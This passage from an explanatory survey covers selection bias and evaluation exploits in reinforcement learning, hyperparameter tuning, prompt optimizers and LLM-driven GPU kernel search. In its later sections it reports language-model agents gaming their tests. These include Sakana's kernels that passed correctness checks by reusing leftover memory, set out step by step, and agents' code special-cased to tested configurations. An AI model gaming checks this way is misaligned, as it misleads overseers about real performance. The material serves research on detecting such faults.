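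The comparison with OpenAI's method changes in the same way. The best OpenAI agent scored 12,775 in every replay, so it would beat the exploiting agent about 22 times out of 30, even though its mean score is only a twentieth as high. Across training runs, the simple strategy's mean score is 13 times that of OpenAI's method, but its median score is 3 times as high.

More replays would still give an average near 263,000. The median protects against the bug only while the exploit works in less than half of the replays. If further training had made it work in 20 replays out of 30, the median would have been close to 1 million as well.

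Another Q*bert agent prolonged its episode without exploiting a bug. It lured an enemy into following it off the edge, losing a life but earning enough points for an extra one, and then repeated the cycle.

### Time-outs and true endings

A time limit also affects what an agent learns. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

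target = reward + γ · (estimated value of the next state)

When the player loses its last life, there is no future reward, so the target is the immediate reward alone. A time-out is different because the game would have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that implementations commonly set the future value to zero in both cases.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely and γ is 0.99. The true value of its state is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the code treats a time-out as an ending, the last step of each episode has a target of 1 when it should be 100. If the states all look alike to the agent and one step in T has the wrong target, the estimate settles at

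1 / (1 − 0.99 · (1 − 1/T))

This gives 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps and 67 for episodes of 200. In tasks where the agent loses a point at every step, the error has the opposite sign. Patterson and colleagues note that states near a time-out then look better than they are, even if the agent is far from its goal.

How to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues argue that if it is, the agent should observe the time remaining. In the Hopper task with a limit of 300 steps, an agent with this information learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This "photo finish" gains distance, but the robot would fall if the episode continued. If the limit is there only for convenience, the training target at a time-out should include the estimated future reward. An agent trained this way on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million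 steps, about two simulated hours.

Mishandled time-outs can bias a comparison if they affect only some candidates. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known result in which a new algorithm, soft actor-critic, beat an older one, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. The original researchers might have used either of two code packages for DDPG, and Patterson and colleagues found that one of them could treat time-outs as endings even when the option to do so was switched off. They cannot tell which package the researchers used, so this may or may not have handicapped DDPG. After they tuned DDPG properly, it was competitive with soft actor-critic when neither began with random exploration.

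### Letting a search set the limit

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the time limit strongly affects learning, because it changes how often an untrained agent reaches the goal by chance. The paper recommends treating the limit as a parameter that a learning system can tune. This is reasonable for training episodes, but if the same setting also controls the test episodes, tuning it can raise the score by changing the test.

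Mountain Car shows how large that effect can be. The agent loses 1 point per step until its car reaches the top of a hill, so under a limit of 200 steps no episode can score below −200. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The short limits made its average score look better and hid most of the variation between runs, because they cut off the worst episodes. The researchers recommend a limit of at least 10,000 steps for this task. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) advises researchers to specify the training and evaluation environments separately and to compare algorithms only in the evaluation environment. A search could then tune the training limit while the evaluation limit stayed fixed.

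None of these studies documents automatic tuning selecting an agent because its episodes never ended. The closest case is the Q*bert exploit, where selection favoured an agent that stopped the game from advancing. But that selection was part of training, and the step limit still ended every episode. For hyperparameter searches, the danger remains a prediction based on the formula r/q and on faults like the one in BattleZone.

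### How current libraries report an ending

Gym, for years the standard interface between agents and simulated tasks, returned a single signal called "done" when an episode stopped. Version 0.26 and its successor Gymnasium replaced this with two signals, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a time-out or another outside interruption. To explain the change, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 its developers checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, and found that only one handled time-outs correctly. They rejected backward-compatible designs because old code would have kept running and silently ignored the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail.

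ALE has reported time-outs separately since 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. The usual limit remains 30 minutes. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments at once, stops Atari episodes by default after 27,000 steps, or 108,000 frames.

Separate signals for true endings and time-outs help only if the game reports its own ending correctly. Sebastian-Griesbach reported in *Pitfall does not terminate after timer runs out* that ALE continued the episode after Pitfall's 20-minute timer expired. The player could no longer move, so nothing happened in the last 10 minutes of a 30-minute episode, which then ended as a time-out instead of a true ending. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games, including Breakout and Tennis, that stay frozen until the player presses a button or moves the joystick. If the agent does neither, it earns nothing and the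 game never ends, so a harness without any limit would run indefinitely.

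## Tuning on small validation sets: AutoML and prompt optimizers

An outer loop can also choose badly when the harness has no bugs, especially if the validation set is small. These cases show how much luck alone can distort the choice.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave an early demonstration in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 points each from two overlapping classes and trained a classifier on each one. The classifier had only three hyperparameters, which they adjusted step by step to reduce its error in four-fold cross-validation. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further tuning fitted random quirks of the 64 points. This type of model suited the problem, since with 4,096 training points and hyperparameters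 tuned on the true error, it misclassified 12.5% of new points, close to the theoretical minimum of about 12.4%.

Researchers often recommended leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each example after training it on all the others, because its scores have almost no bias, or systematic error. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance, or random error, matters at least as much for choosing a configuration, since a bias that all configurations share does not change their ranking. They found that the effects of tuning on a noisy score were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms, so a comparison of two algorithms may mostly reflect their tuning.

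Tuning by hand carries the same risk. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who try several ways of filling in missing data are also tuning, often without realizing or reporting it.

### Overtuning in AutoML

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often tuning goes too far in practice. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the best validation score so far. They define

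overtuning = incumbent's test error − lowest test error of any incumbent so far

relative overtuning = overtuning / (first configuration's test error − lowest test error of any incumbent so far)

An invented search shows how the two measures work:

| Trial at which the incumbent changed | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% |
| 8 | 17% | 18% |
| 40 | 15% | 17% |
| 300 | 14% | 19% |

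The final incumbent has an overtuning of 2 points because the developer would have done better to stop at trial 40. Its relative overtuning is 2 / (21 − 17) = 0.5, so the search lost half of the improvement it had found. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration. Inflation can occur without overtuning. At trial 40 the validation error was already 2 points too low, but no earlier incumbent was better.

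Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, all using random search or a fixed grid. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% of runs the value was above 1, meaning tuning chose a configuration that did worse on test data than the default or the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

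These percentages exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which no incumbent beat the first configuration by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the relative measure would divide by almost zero. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended below their starting point, since a search whose first configuration was the best can only stay level or get worse.

To find out what makes overtuning more likely, the researchers analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. The searches covered four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three data sizes and four ways of splitting the data. The fitted statistical models imply these effects, with all else equal:

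| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five rounds of 5-fold cross-validation instead of one validation split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

Log loss scores the predicted probabilities, not just the predicted class, and ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Elastic Net is a simple linear model, while CatBoost combines many decision trees and can fit far more complicated patterns. The choice of algorithm had the largest effect on overtuning, although repeated cross-validation removed much of it in the flexible models. Longer searches also raised the odds of overtuning, but the fitted curve flattened after about three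 quarters of the 500 trials.

In searches of 250 trials, two Bayesian optimization methods overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. One also chose configurations that performed slightly better on test data. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model inside the search may smooth out some of the noise in the scores.

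Some of the remedies they examined worked only in certain settings. Stopping a Bayesian search early reduced overtuning a little, perhaps because it also prevents the search from finding better configurations. According to Schneider and colleagues, Julien-Charles Lévesque's 2018 study of 118 data sets found that setting aside extra data just for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because less data remained for tuning.

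Another remedy, reshuffling, draws a new split into training and validation data for each configuration. It slightly increased overtuning overall, but helped when the search used a single validation split and ROC AUC. In that setting, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and brought the final choice 0.6 points closer to the best configuration tried. It also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 5.5 points, so a developer who judged methods by that gap would have rejected reshuffling even though it chose better models.

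### An unbiased estimate that misled the search

Overtuning can be much worse when a few records dominate the score. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, studied developers who use records of an old decision rule to train a new one. An online shop, for example, knows which products its old recommender showed and which of them customers clicked on, but not what they would have done with other products. A standard estimate of the new rule's performance reweights the records:

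estimated performance = average of (new rule's probability of the recorded action / old rule's probability of it) × reward

If the old recommender showed a product 10% of the time and the new one would show it 50% of the time, each click on it counts five times. This gives an unbiased estimate of the new recommender's click rate as long as the old one had some chance of showing every product the new one might show. But if the probabilities are 1% and 90%, each click counts 90 times. In 1,000 records, the product appears only about ten times, and a single extra click raises the estimated click rate by 9 percentage points.

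Saito and Nomura ran searches of 1,000 trials on simulated data, with 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for validation. They used the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a common form of Bayesian optimization. Each search started with the old rule as its current best, and the validation score rose in every setting. When the old rule chose at random, the search found a much better one. When the old rule was moderately good, true performance hardly changed. When the old rule already reached 97% of the best possible performance, the search replaced it with a substantially worse one. A developer who saw only the validation scores would have thought the new rule was a large improvement.

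The loss from choosing the winner instead of the truly best setting can be written as

loss = (best setting's score − winner's score) + (winner's inflation − best setting's inflation)

If the search tried the best setting, the first bracket is at most zero, because the winner has the highest score. Any loss must therefore come from the winner being more overestimated than the best setting. TPE tried heavily overestimated settings more often than random search. It reached higher validation scores, but its true performance was no better with the first two old rules and worse with the near-optimal one. Selection was enough to mislead the search even though the estimate for each setting was unbiased. In refugee placement, by contrast, Bastani and colleagues traced false gains to biased models.

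Saito and Nomura propose two corrections. The first replaces each score with a lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a multiple of its standard error. This penalizes settings whose scores depend on a few heavily weighted records. The second mixes each new rule with the old one. After every trial, a statistical test checks whether the old rule is significantly better or worse than the new one. The more often the test finds the old rule better, the more weight that rule gets in the mixture. If the test finds it better every time, the search returns the old rule unchanged.

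When the old rule was near-optimal, the confidence bound improved the final result by 1.6% and the mixing improved it by 23.6%. The benefit therefore came mostly from staying close to a rule that was already good, but the mixing slowed the search when the old rule was random. On real records from a fashion retailer, the corrected method's estimated click rate was only about 0.3% higher (relative, averaged over five runs), so the evidence for the method comes mainly from simulation.

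### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Developers now run similar searches over prompts, often with very few test questions. For example, Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instruction. In each of 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a fixed set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang call this greedy acceptance.

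These comparisons are noisy. If a rewrite changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of questions, the measured gain in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on 16 questions and 2 on 256. Real improvements are also less common after the first round. When Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions, the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the current prompt.

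Their main study had a design fixed in advance, with eight runs per setting and two Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting customer messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). These are the averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Setting | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions |
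|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Random error shrinks as questions are added, but inflation from an evaluation bug would not. More questions also led to better instructions on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K was within the noise.

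On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy stayed about the same. Hu and Tang had expected true accuracy to fall, because their model of repeated harmful changes predicts a decline and their first experiments seemed to show one. The decline did not recur in the main study. Their model assumes new test questions in every round, but these loops reused the same ones.

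### How a reused test set protects a lucky incumbent

A candidate's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's. If the incumbent won partly by luck, its score stays inflated for as long as the loop uses the same questions, and every challenger has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, and it got either 10 or 12 of the 16 questions right. Ten is close to its true level, while 12 is lucky. If each challenger's luck is independent of the incumbent's, the chance that it gets a higher score is:

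| Challenger's true accuracy | Against a score of 10 | Against a score of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 49% | 13% |
| 55% | 20% | 3% |

The incumbent's lucky score blocks most of the better challengers and nearly all of the worse ones. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how many challengers of each kind appear. In practice, the effect is weaker because rewrites of the same instruction get many of the same questions right, so they share some of the incumbent's luck.

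The loop records fit this account. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were 9.1 points too high on average. Gains from later changes, which were compared with an incumbent chosen on the same questions, were 5.2 points too high, although the model for new questions predicts 9.7. The incumbent's inflation therefore kept growing, but more slowly. After correcting for how easy the questions were for the starting instruction, this inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten.

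It is less clear whether lock-in blocks many real improvements. In separate runs with 256 questions, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent's score fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten rounds. About 16% of the late rewrites scored better than the incumbent on the held-out questions, but most of these gains were too small to distinguish from noise.

In a small test with 64 questions and three runs, Hu and Tang drew a new set of questions in every round. The loop accepted twice as many changes as when it reused the same questions, but it gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are few, and the loop with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. But when most proposals are harmful, a lucky score may help more than it hurts, because it is hard to beat.

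### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most changes do harm, a loop should seemingly demand more than a higher score. Shrinkage shows how much more. Suppose the true effects of the changes average μ, with a standard deviation of s, and the measured gain has independent noise with a standard deviation of e. A change then has a positive expected effect only if

measured gain > −μ · e² / s²

With μ = −3 and s = 5 points, the threshold is about 7.7 points for 16 questions, where the noise is 8 points, and about 0.5 points for 256 questions, where the noise is 2 points. Hu and Tang built a rule of this kind and estimated μ and s from earlier runs. Their version also allows for the noise that candidates share. They also tested two simpler rules. One required a statistically significant win over the incumbent. The other chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only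 if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

The stricter rules did better when each decision was judged on its own with new questions. With 16 questions, the greedy rule lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the shrinkage rule raised it by 0.28. The shrinkage rule did better mainly because it accepted changes less often, 8% of the time compared with 44% for the greedy rule. More than half of the changes the shrinkage rule accepted were still harmful.

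Over whole runs, none of the rules beat greedy acceptance. With 16 questions, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. The rule that split the questions ended 1.6 points lower, a difference within the noise. The significance test did worst on TREC, where it finished 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. With 16 questions, a rewrite that does no worse than the current prompt on any question must do better on at least five to pass this test. The test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 69.

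Lock-in may explain part of the difference. The test of single decisions used new questions every time, so under greedy acceptance a rewrite did not have to beat an inflated incumbent score. In a real loop, the incumbent's lucky score already makes rewrites harder to accept, and a stricter rule makes it harder still. On TREC, many of the early rewrites were also large improvements, so a stricter rule could reject changes that would have helped a lot.

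### Checking a loop's reported gain

A developer who cannot prevent inflation can still measure it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on audit questions that the loop had never used. They compared this with the loop's own figure and with a shrunken version of it, over 151 runs whose selection sets had 16 questions:

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
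|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrunken score | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 audit questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 audit questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 audit questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage was nearly right on average but off by up to 8.5 points within a single setting. It estimates the noise from the differences between candidates in one round, so it misses any boost they all get from a set of questions that happens to suit them.

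An audit of 64 questions takes a tenth as much compute as the search and removes the average error. But its typical error is about 6 points, nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. The audit can show that a reported gain of 30 points is mostly luck, but not whether an instruction is 3 points better. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a 3-point improvement would take a few hundred questions.

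### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers. GEPA has a language model study failures on small batches of training examples and propose new instructions. It keeps a pool of candidates and returns the one with the best score on a fixed validation set. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions at the start and searches among them with Bayesian optimization. In these tests it had 16 instructions and 24 trials. A larger Qwen model wrote the instructions and Qwen3.5-4B carried them out. The table shows the average gain over the starting prompt in five runs, with GEPA stopped after 2,250 evaluations:

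| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation questions, GEPA's measured gain exceeded its true gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. The gap was about as large when GEPA started from a good prompt. Validation scores then rose by 25 points on both tasks, while the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA uses these validation scores to choose a prompt, but its published results come from separate test sets.

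Despite the inflated scores, GEPA found prompts as good with 16 validation questions as with 256. Scoring each prompt on fewer questions uses less of the budget, so its pool grew to 91 candidates, compared with 9 for the larger set. The larger pool appears to have made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from in both cases, so it better isolates the effect of validation set size on the choice. The larger set doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC, and the improvement appeared in all five runs.

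Very small sets also produce ties. In three of MIPROv2's ten runs with 16 questions, six to nine candidates shared the top score. MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

### When the best prompt does no better than chance

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared the best prompt's gain with the gain luck would produce. They ran several prompt optimizers, including GEPA, on the language model Gemma 3 12B. One task was to recognize toxic comments that mention one of eight identity groups, and each prompt's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The best of 36 prompts beat the starting prompt by 1.9 percentage points.

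The researchers resampled the test comments 4,000 times to find the gain expected from luck alone. Each time, they subtracted every prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one, and recorded the largest gain that remained. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt had actually gained. On a second task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt's gain was larger than chance would explain.

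Across all their tasks, four optimized prompts significantly improved accuracy on the group where the starting prompt had done worst. None of these gains carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. One prompt significantly reduced accuracy on both models, and another, from GEPA, reduced it on GPT-4o-mini. If the prompts had been selected by luck, their gains would have shrunk towards zero on a new model, but not turned into losses. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the searches had fitted these prompts to the model used in the search.

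## Evolved programs: GPU code and mathematical constructions

A loop that rewrites a prompt can also rewrite a program. In evolutionary program search, a language model receives one or more existing programs with their scores and writes new versions. A harness runs each version, checks its output and scores it, and the best versions go into the model's next prompt. *Metal-Sci* (2026) describes the simplest form, called (1+1), in which each round produces one altered child from one parent, and the child replaces the parent only if it scores higher. Larger systems keep an archive of programs and show the model several at once.

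A program has more ways to affect its own score than a learning rate or a prompt. The program often runs in the same process as the harness, so it may be able to read the harness's memory, detect which test case it is running on, or skip the work.

Most of the documented cases involve GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make large models cheaper to train and run. Kernels also look easy to score, since the harness can compare their output and running time with those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

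### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reported, the company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks that range from single operations to whole neural networks. For each task, the system works as follows:

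1. A language model translates the PyTorch code into a kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives a wrong result, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again.
2. The system shows a group of language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for four new ones.
3. The harness tests and times the new kernels and adds them to the archive.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds, which gives 40 kernels per task, and keeps the fastest correct one.

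The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250. The advertised figures came from a few extreme cases. One kernel was 57 times as fast as PyTorch at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, and another was 112 times as fast at a sequence of convolution, normalization and averaging.

Outside users soon reran the kernels and found that one with a claimed 150-fold speedup was slower than PyTorch. A user of X called main_horse helped identify the cause, a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's apology, which says that the exploit worked "in a number of cases" and that the system could also find other exploits. An amended version of the February paper describes these as "a small percentage of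 cases". Even a small percentage can matter a great deal when the system keeps only the fastest of 40 kernels and the company advertises the most extreme results.

### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, describes the exploit as a kernel that does nothing and reuses memory. A typical version works like this:

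1. The harness runs the PyTorch code, which writes the correct answer to a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness releases the block for reuse, but the numbers remain in it.
3. The new kernel requests memory for its own output and receives the same block, uncleared.
4. The kernel writes nothing, or only part of the answer.
5. The harness reads the block, finds the correct answer there and accepts the kernel.

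The measured time is very short because the kernel has done little or no work. According to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Sakana AI averaged its timings over 2,000 runs. Averaging removes nearly all the random variation but none of this error. More test inputs would not help either, because PyTorch leaves a correct answer in memory for each one. Running the new kernel before the PyTorch code would expose the fault.

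Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs and looked for exploitative code. If they ran the accuracy check in the same order, a kernel that reused memory would have passed that check too.

### The revised results

In September 2025 Sakana AI published a revised system and a new benchmark, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first ran the new system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded tasks they considered compromised, the average fell to 1.49x.

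Their list of compromised tasks has 88 entries. Some tasks had outputs that were always close to zero or hardly depended on the input, so a kernel could pass without doing the full calculation. About 60 tasks were listed only because a language model had judged their PyTorch code inefficient. If both speedups are simple averages over tasks, the excluded tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2.

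Two kernels show how different these faults can be. The first multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as the PyTorch code. The PyTorch code performs a full matrix multiplication, even though almost all the entries of a diagonal matrix are zero. The kernel just multiplies each row by one number. It gives the correct answer and the speedup is real, but a programmer could get much of the same gain by rewriting the PyTorch code.

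The second kernel is 124 times as fast on a task that applies a convolution, averages the result and then takes a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the softmax is always 1 and the final output is a constant. The kernel writes that constant, so it is also correct for every input. Its code still contains the convolution but never uses the result, so the compiler can probably remove it. The error is in the task, which was meant to measure the speed of a convolution.

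The February paper highlighted eight kernels from the two simpler levels. Six of them, including those with the 57-fold and 112-fold speedups, were for tasks now on the compromised list. The revised results do not show how much of the original gain was false, because they come from a new run with different language models and because the February paper reported medians rather than averages.

On the new benchmark, which checks kernels under several settings, the best speedups were about 2.5x. The search still timed each kernel on a single input size. When the researchers tried other sizes, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

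The revised system also uses language models to check each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors before testing. These reviewers judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error, and raised the share of working proposals from 55–70% to 80–85% for the standard forward calculations. The figures don't measure how well the reviewers would detect a kernel that exploits the harness.

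Sakana AI published about 30,000 of the February kernels, so other researchers have to deal with them too. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its system with this archive on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it exploited the test or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. This focuses the review on the kernels whose false scores are most likely to affect the result.

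### Recurring faults and hardware limits

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four faults that recur in KernelBench results:

| Fault | What happens | Why the score misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No new kernel | The program calls an existing library routine | The answer is right, but the program avoids the task |
| Unused kernel | The program contains a new kernel but never runs it | The measured speed belongs to other code |
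| Memory reuse | The kernel leaves an earlier answer in place | The harness accepts work that the kernel did not do |
| Wrong timing | The calculation runs in one GPU queue while the harness times another | The measured time is too short |

The lab warns that new exploits appear after it fixes known ones, and recommends inspecting any high-scoring output by hand. It also suggests calculating the shortest time the hardware could take, a check that does not require knowing the exploit.

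Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used in the example, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the two matrices and writing the result takes at least another 0.03 milliseconds, but the processor can do this at the same time. The limit is therefore the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds, and anything faster must be an error. It also caps the possible speedup:

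largest possible speedup = PyTorch's time / hardware limit

If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, no correct kernel can be more than 1.45 times as fast. This check would reject a claimed 150-fold speedup before anyone read the code, but it catches only large errors and would miss a false 1.3-fold speedup. The calculation must also count only the work the task requires, because a limit based on full matrix multiplication would wrongly reject the diagonal-matrix kernel.

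*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia benchmark, applies the same idea to the score itself. It measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware limit rather than how much faster it runs than existing software, so comparison with an inefficient PyTorch program no longer makes a new kernel look good.

KernelBench v0.1 also repairs the tasks. Dozens of them had taken only microseconds to run, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between good and bad code. The lab enlarged the inputs, which raised the time for one simple operation from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. It also reordered operations that had cancelled each other out, including a softmax that always produced 1.

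### More steps, more false gains

The HalfCheetah study could not show whether a larger search made exploitation worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) compares searches of different lengths. Language-model agents repeatedly improved code using the results of public tests, and the researchers scored the same code on held-out tests. They analysed thousands of runs with three models and five agent designs, using tasks from KernelBench and from ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems unrelated to the similarly named Atari environment.

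In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the public score improved but performance on the held-out tests did not. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The paper calls all these cases reward hacking, meaning an agent raises its score without achieving the intended goal. But that definition also covers ordinary overfitting and luck, so the rise is consistent with both the optimizer's curse and the rare-bug model. Telling them apart would require knowing why each gain failed to carry over.

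The researchers also tried asking the agent to criticize its own work, either at random or after a large jump in the score. This lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings. It did not consistently lower the rate on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

### Kernels written for the test configurations

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined individual failures. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels for an Apple processor, covering 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. The 65 searches each ran for 10 to 15 rounds, used the (1+1) method, and scored kernels on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes. The harness then scored each search's final kernel once on a held-out configuration.

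In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the configurations used for selection. Sixteen of these wins (30%) did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Ten of the 16 kernels were slower there than the starting kernel, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers. These are some of the cases:

| Task and model | Speedup in selection | Held-out speedup | Cause |
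|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for polynomials of degree 2 |
| 3D Fourier transform, GPT | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for the tested sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication, Opus | 2.10 | 0.34 | Shared code overloads the processor in another mode |
| LogUp-GKR, Gemini | 36.5 | Wrong answer | Wrong constant in code that the tests never ran |
| Bucket scatter, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 | Method suits only evenly spread data |
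| Goldilocks transform, Gemini | 1.40 | 1.01 | Starting kernel was already at the hardware limit |

Gallego attributes nine failures to code tuned for the tested configurations, two to code that was wrong on untested ones, and three to a general method that suited only the test data. The other two were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement on the held-out configuration. The 30% figure is therefore not a rate of cheating. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 44% if the 53 wins are treated as independent. All the results come from one type of processor.

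Nobody told the models to exploit the tests, and the instructions for the sumcheck task prohibited hard-coding the test values. The winning kernel didn't break this rule, because it read the polynomial's degree at run time, but it used fast code only if the degree was 2. Searching the program text for such conditions would find many of these kernels, but not the carry-less multiplication kernel, which has no special condition and is slow in the other mode only because that mode uses the same code many more times.

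The held-out test was also flawed, because three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels contained code written for that configuration. These kernels passed, so they count as successes in the 30% figure. Gallego then repeated the searches for these tasks with and without the disclosure, and the code written for the held-out configuration disappeared without it. For one task and model, the held-out speedup was 2.31 with the disclosure and 0.68 without it.

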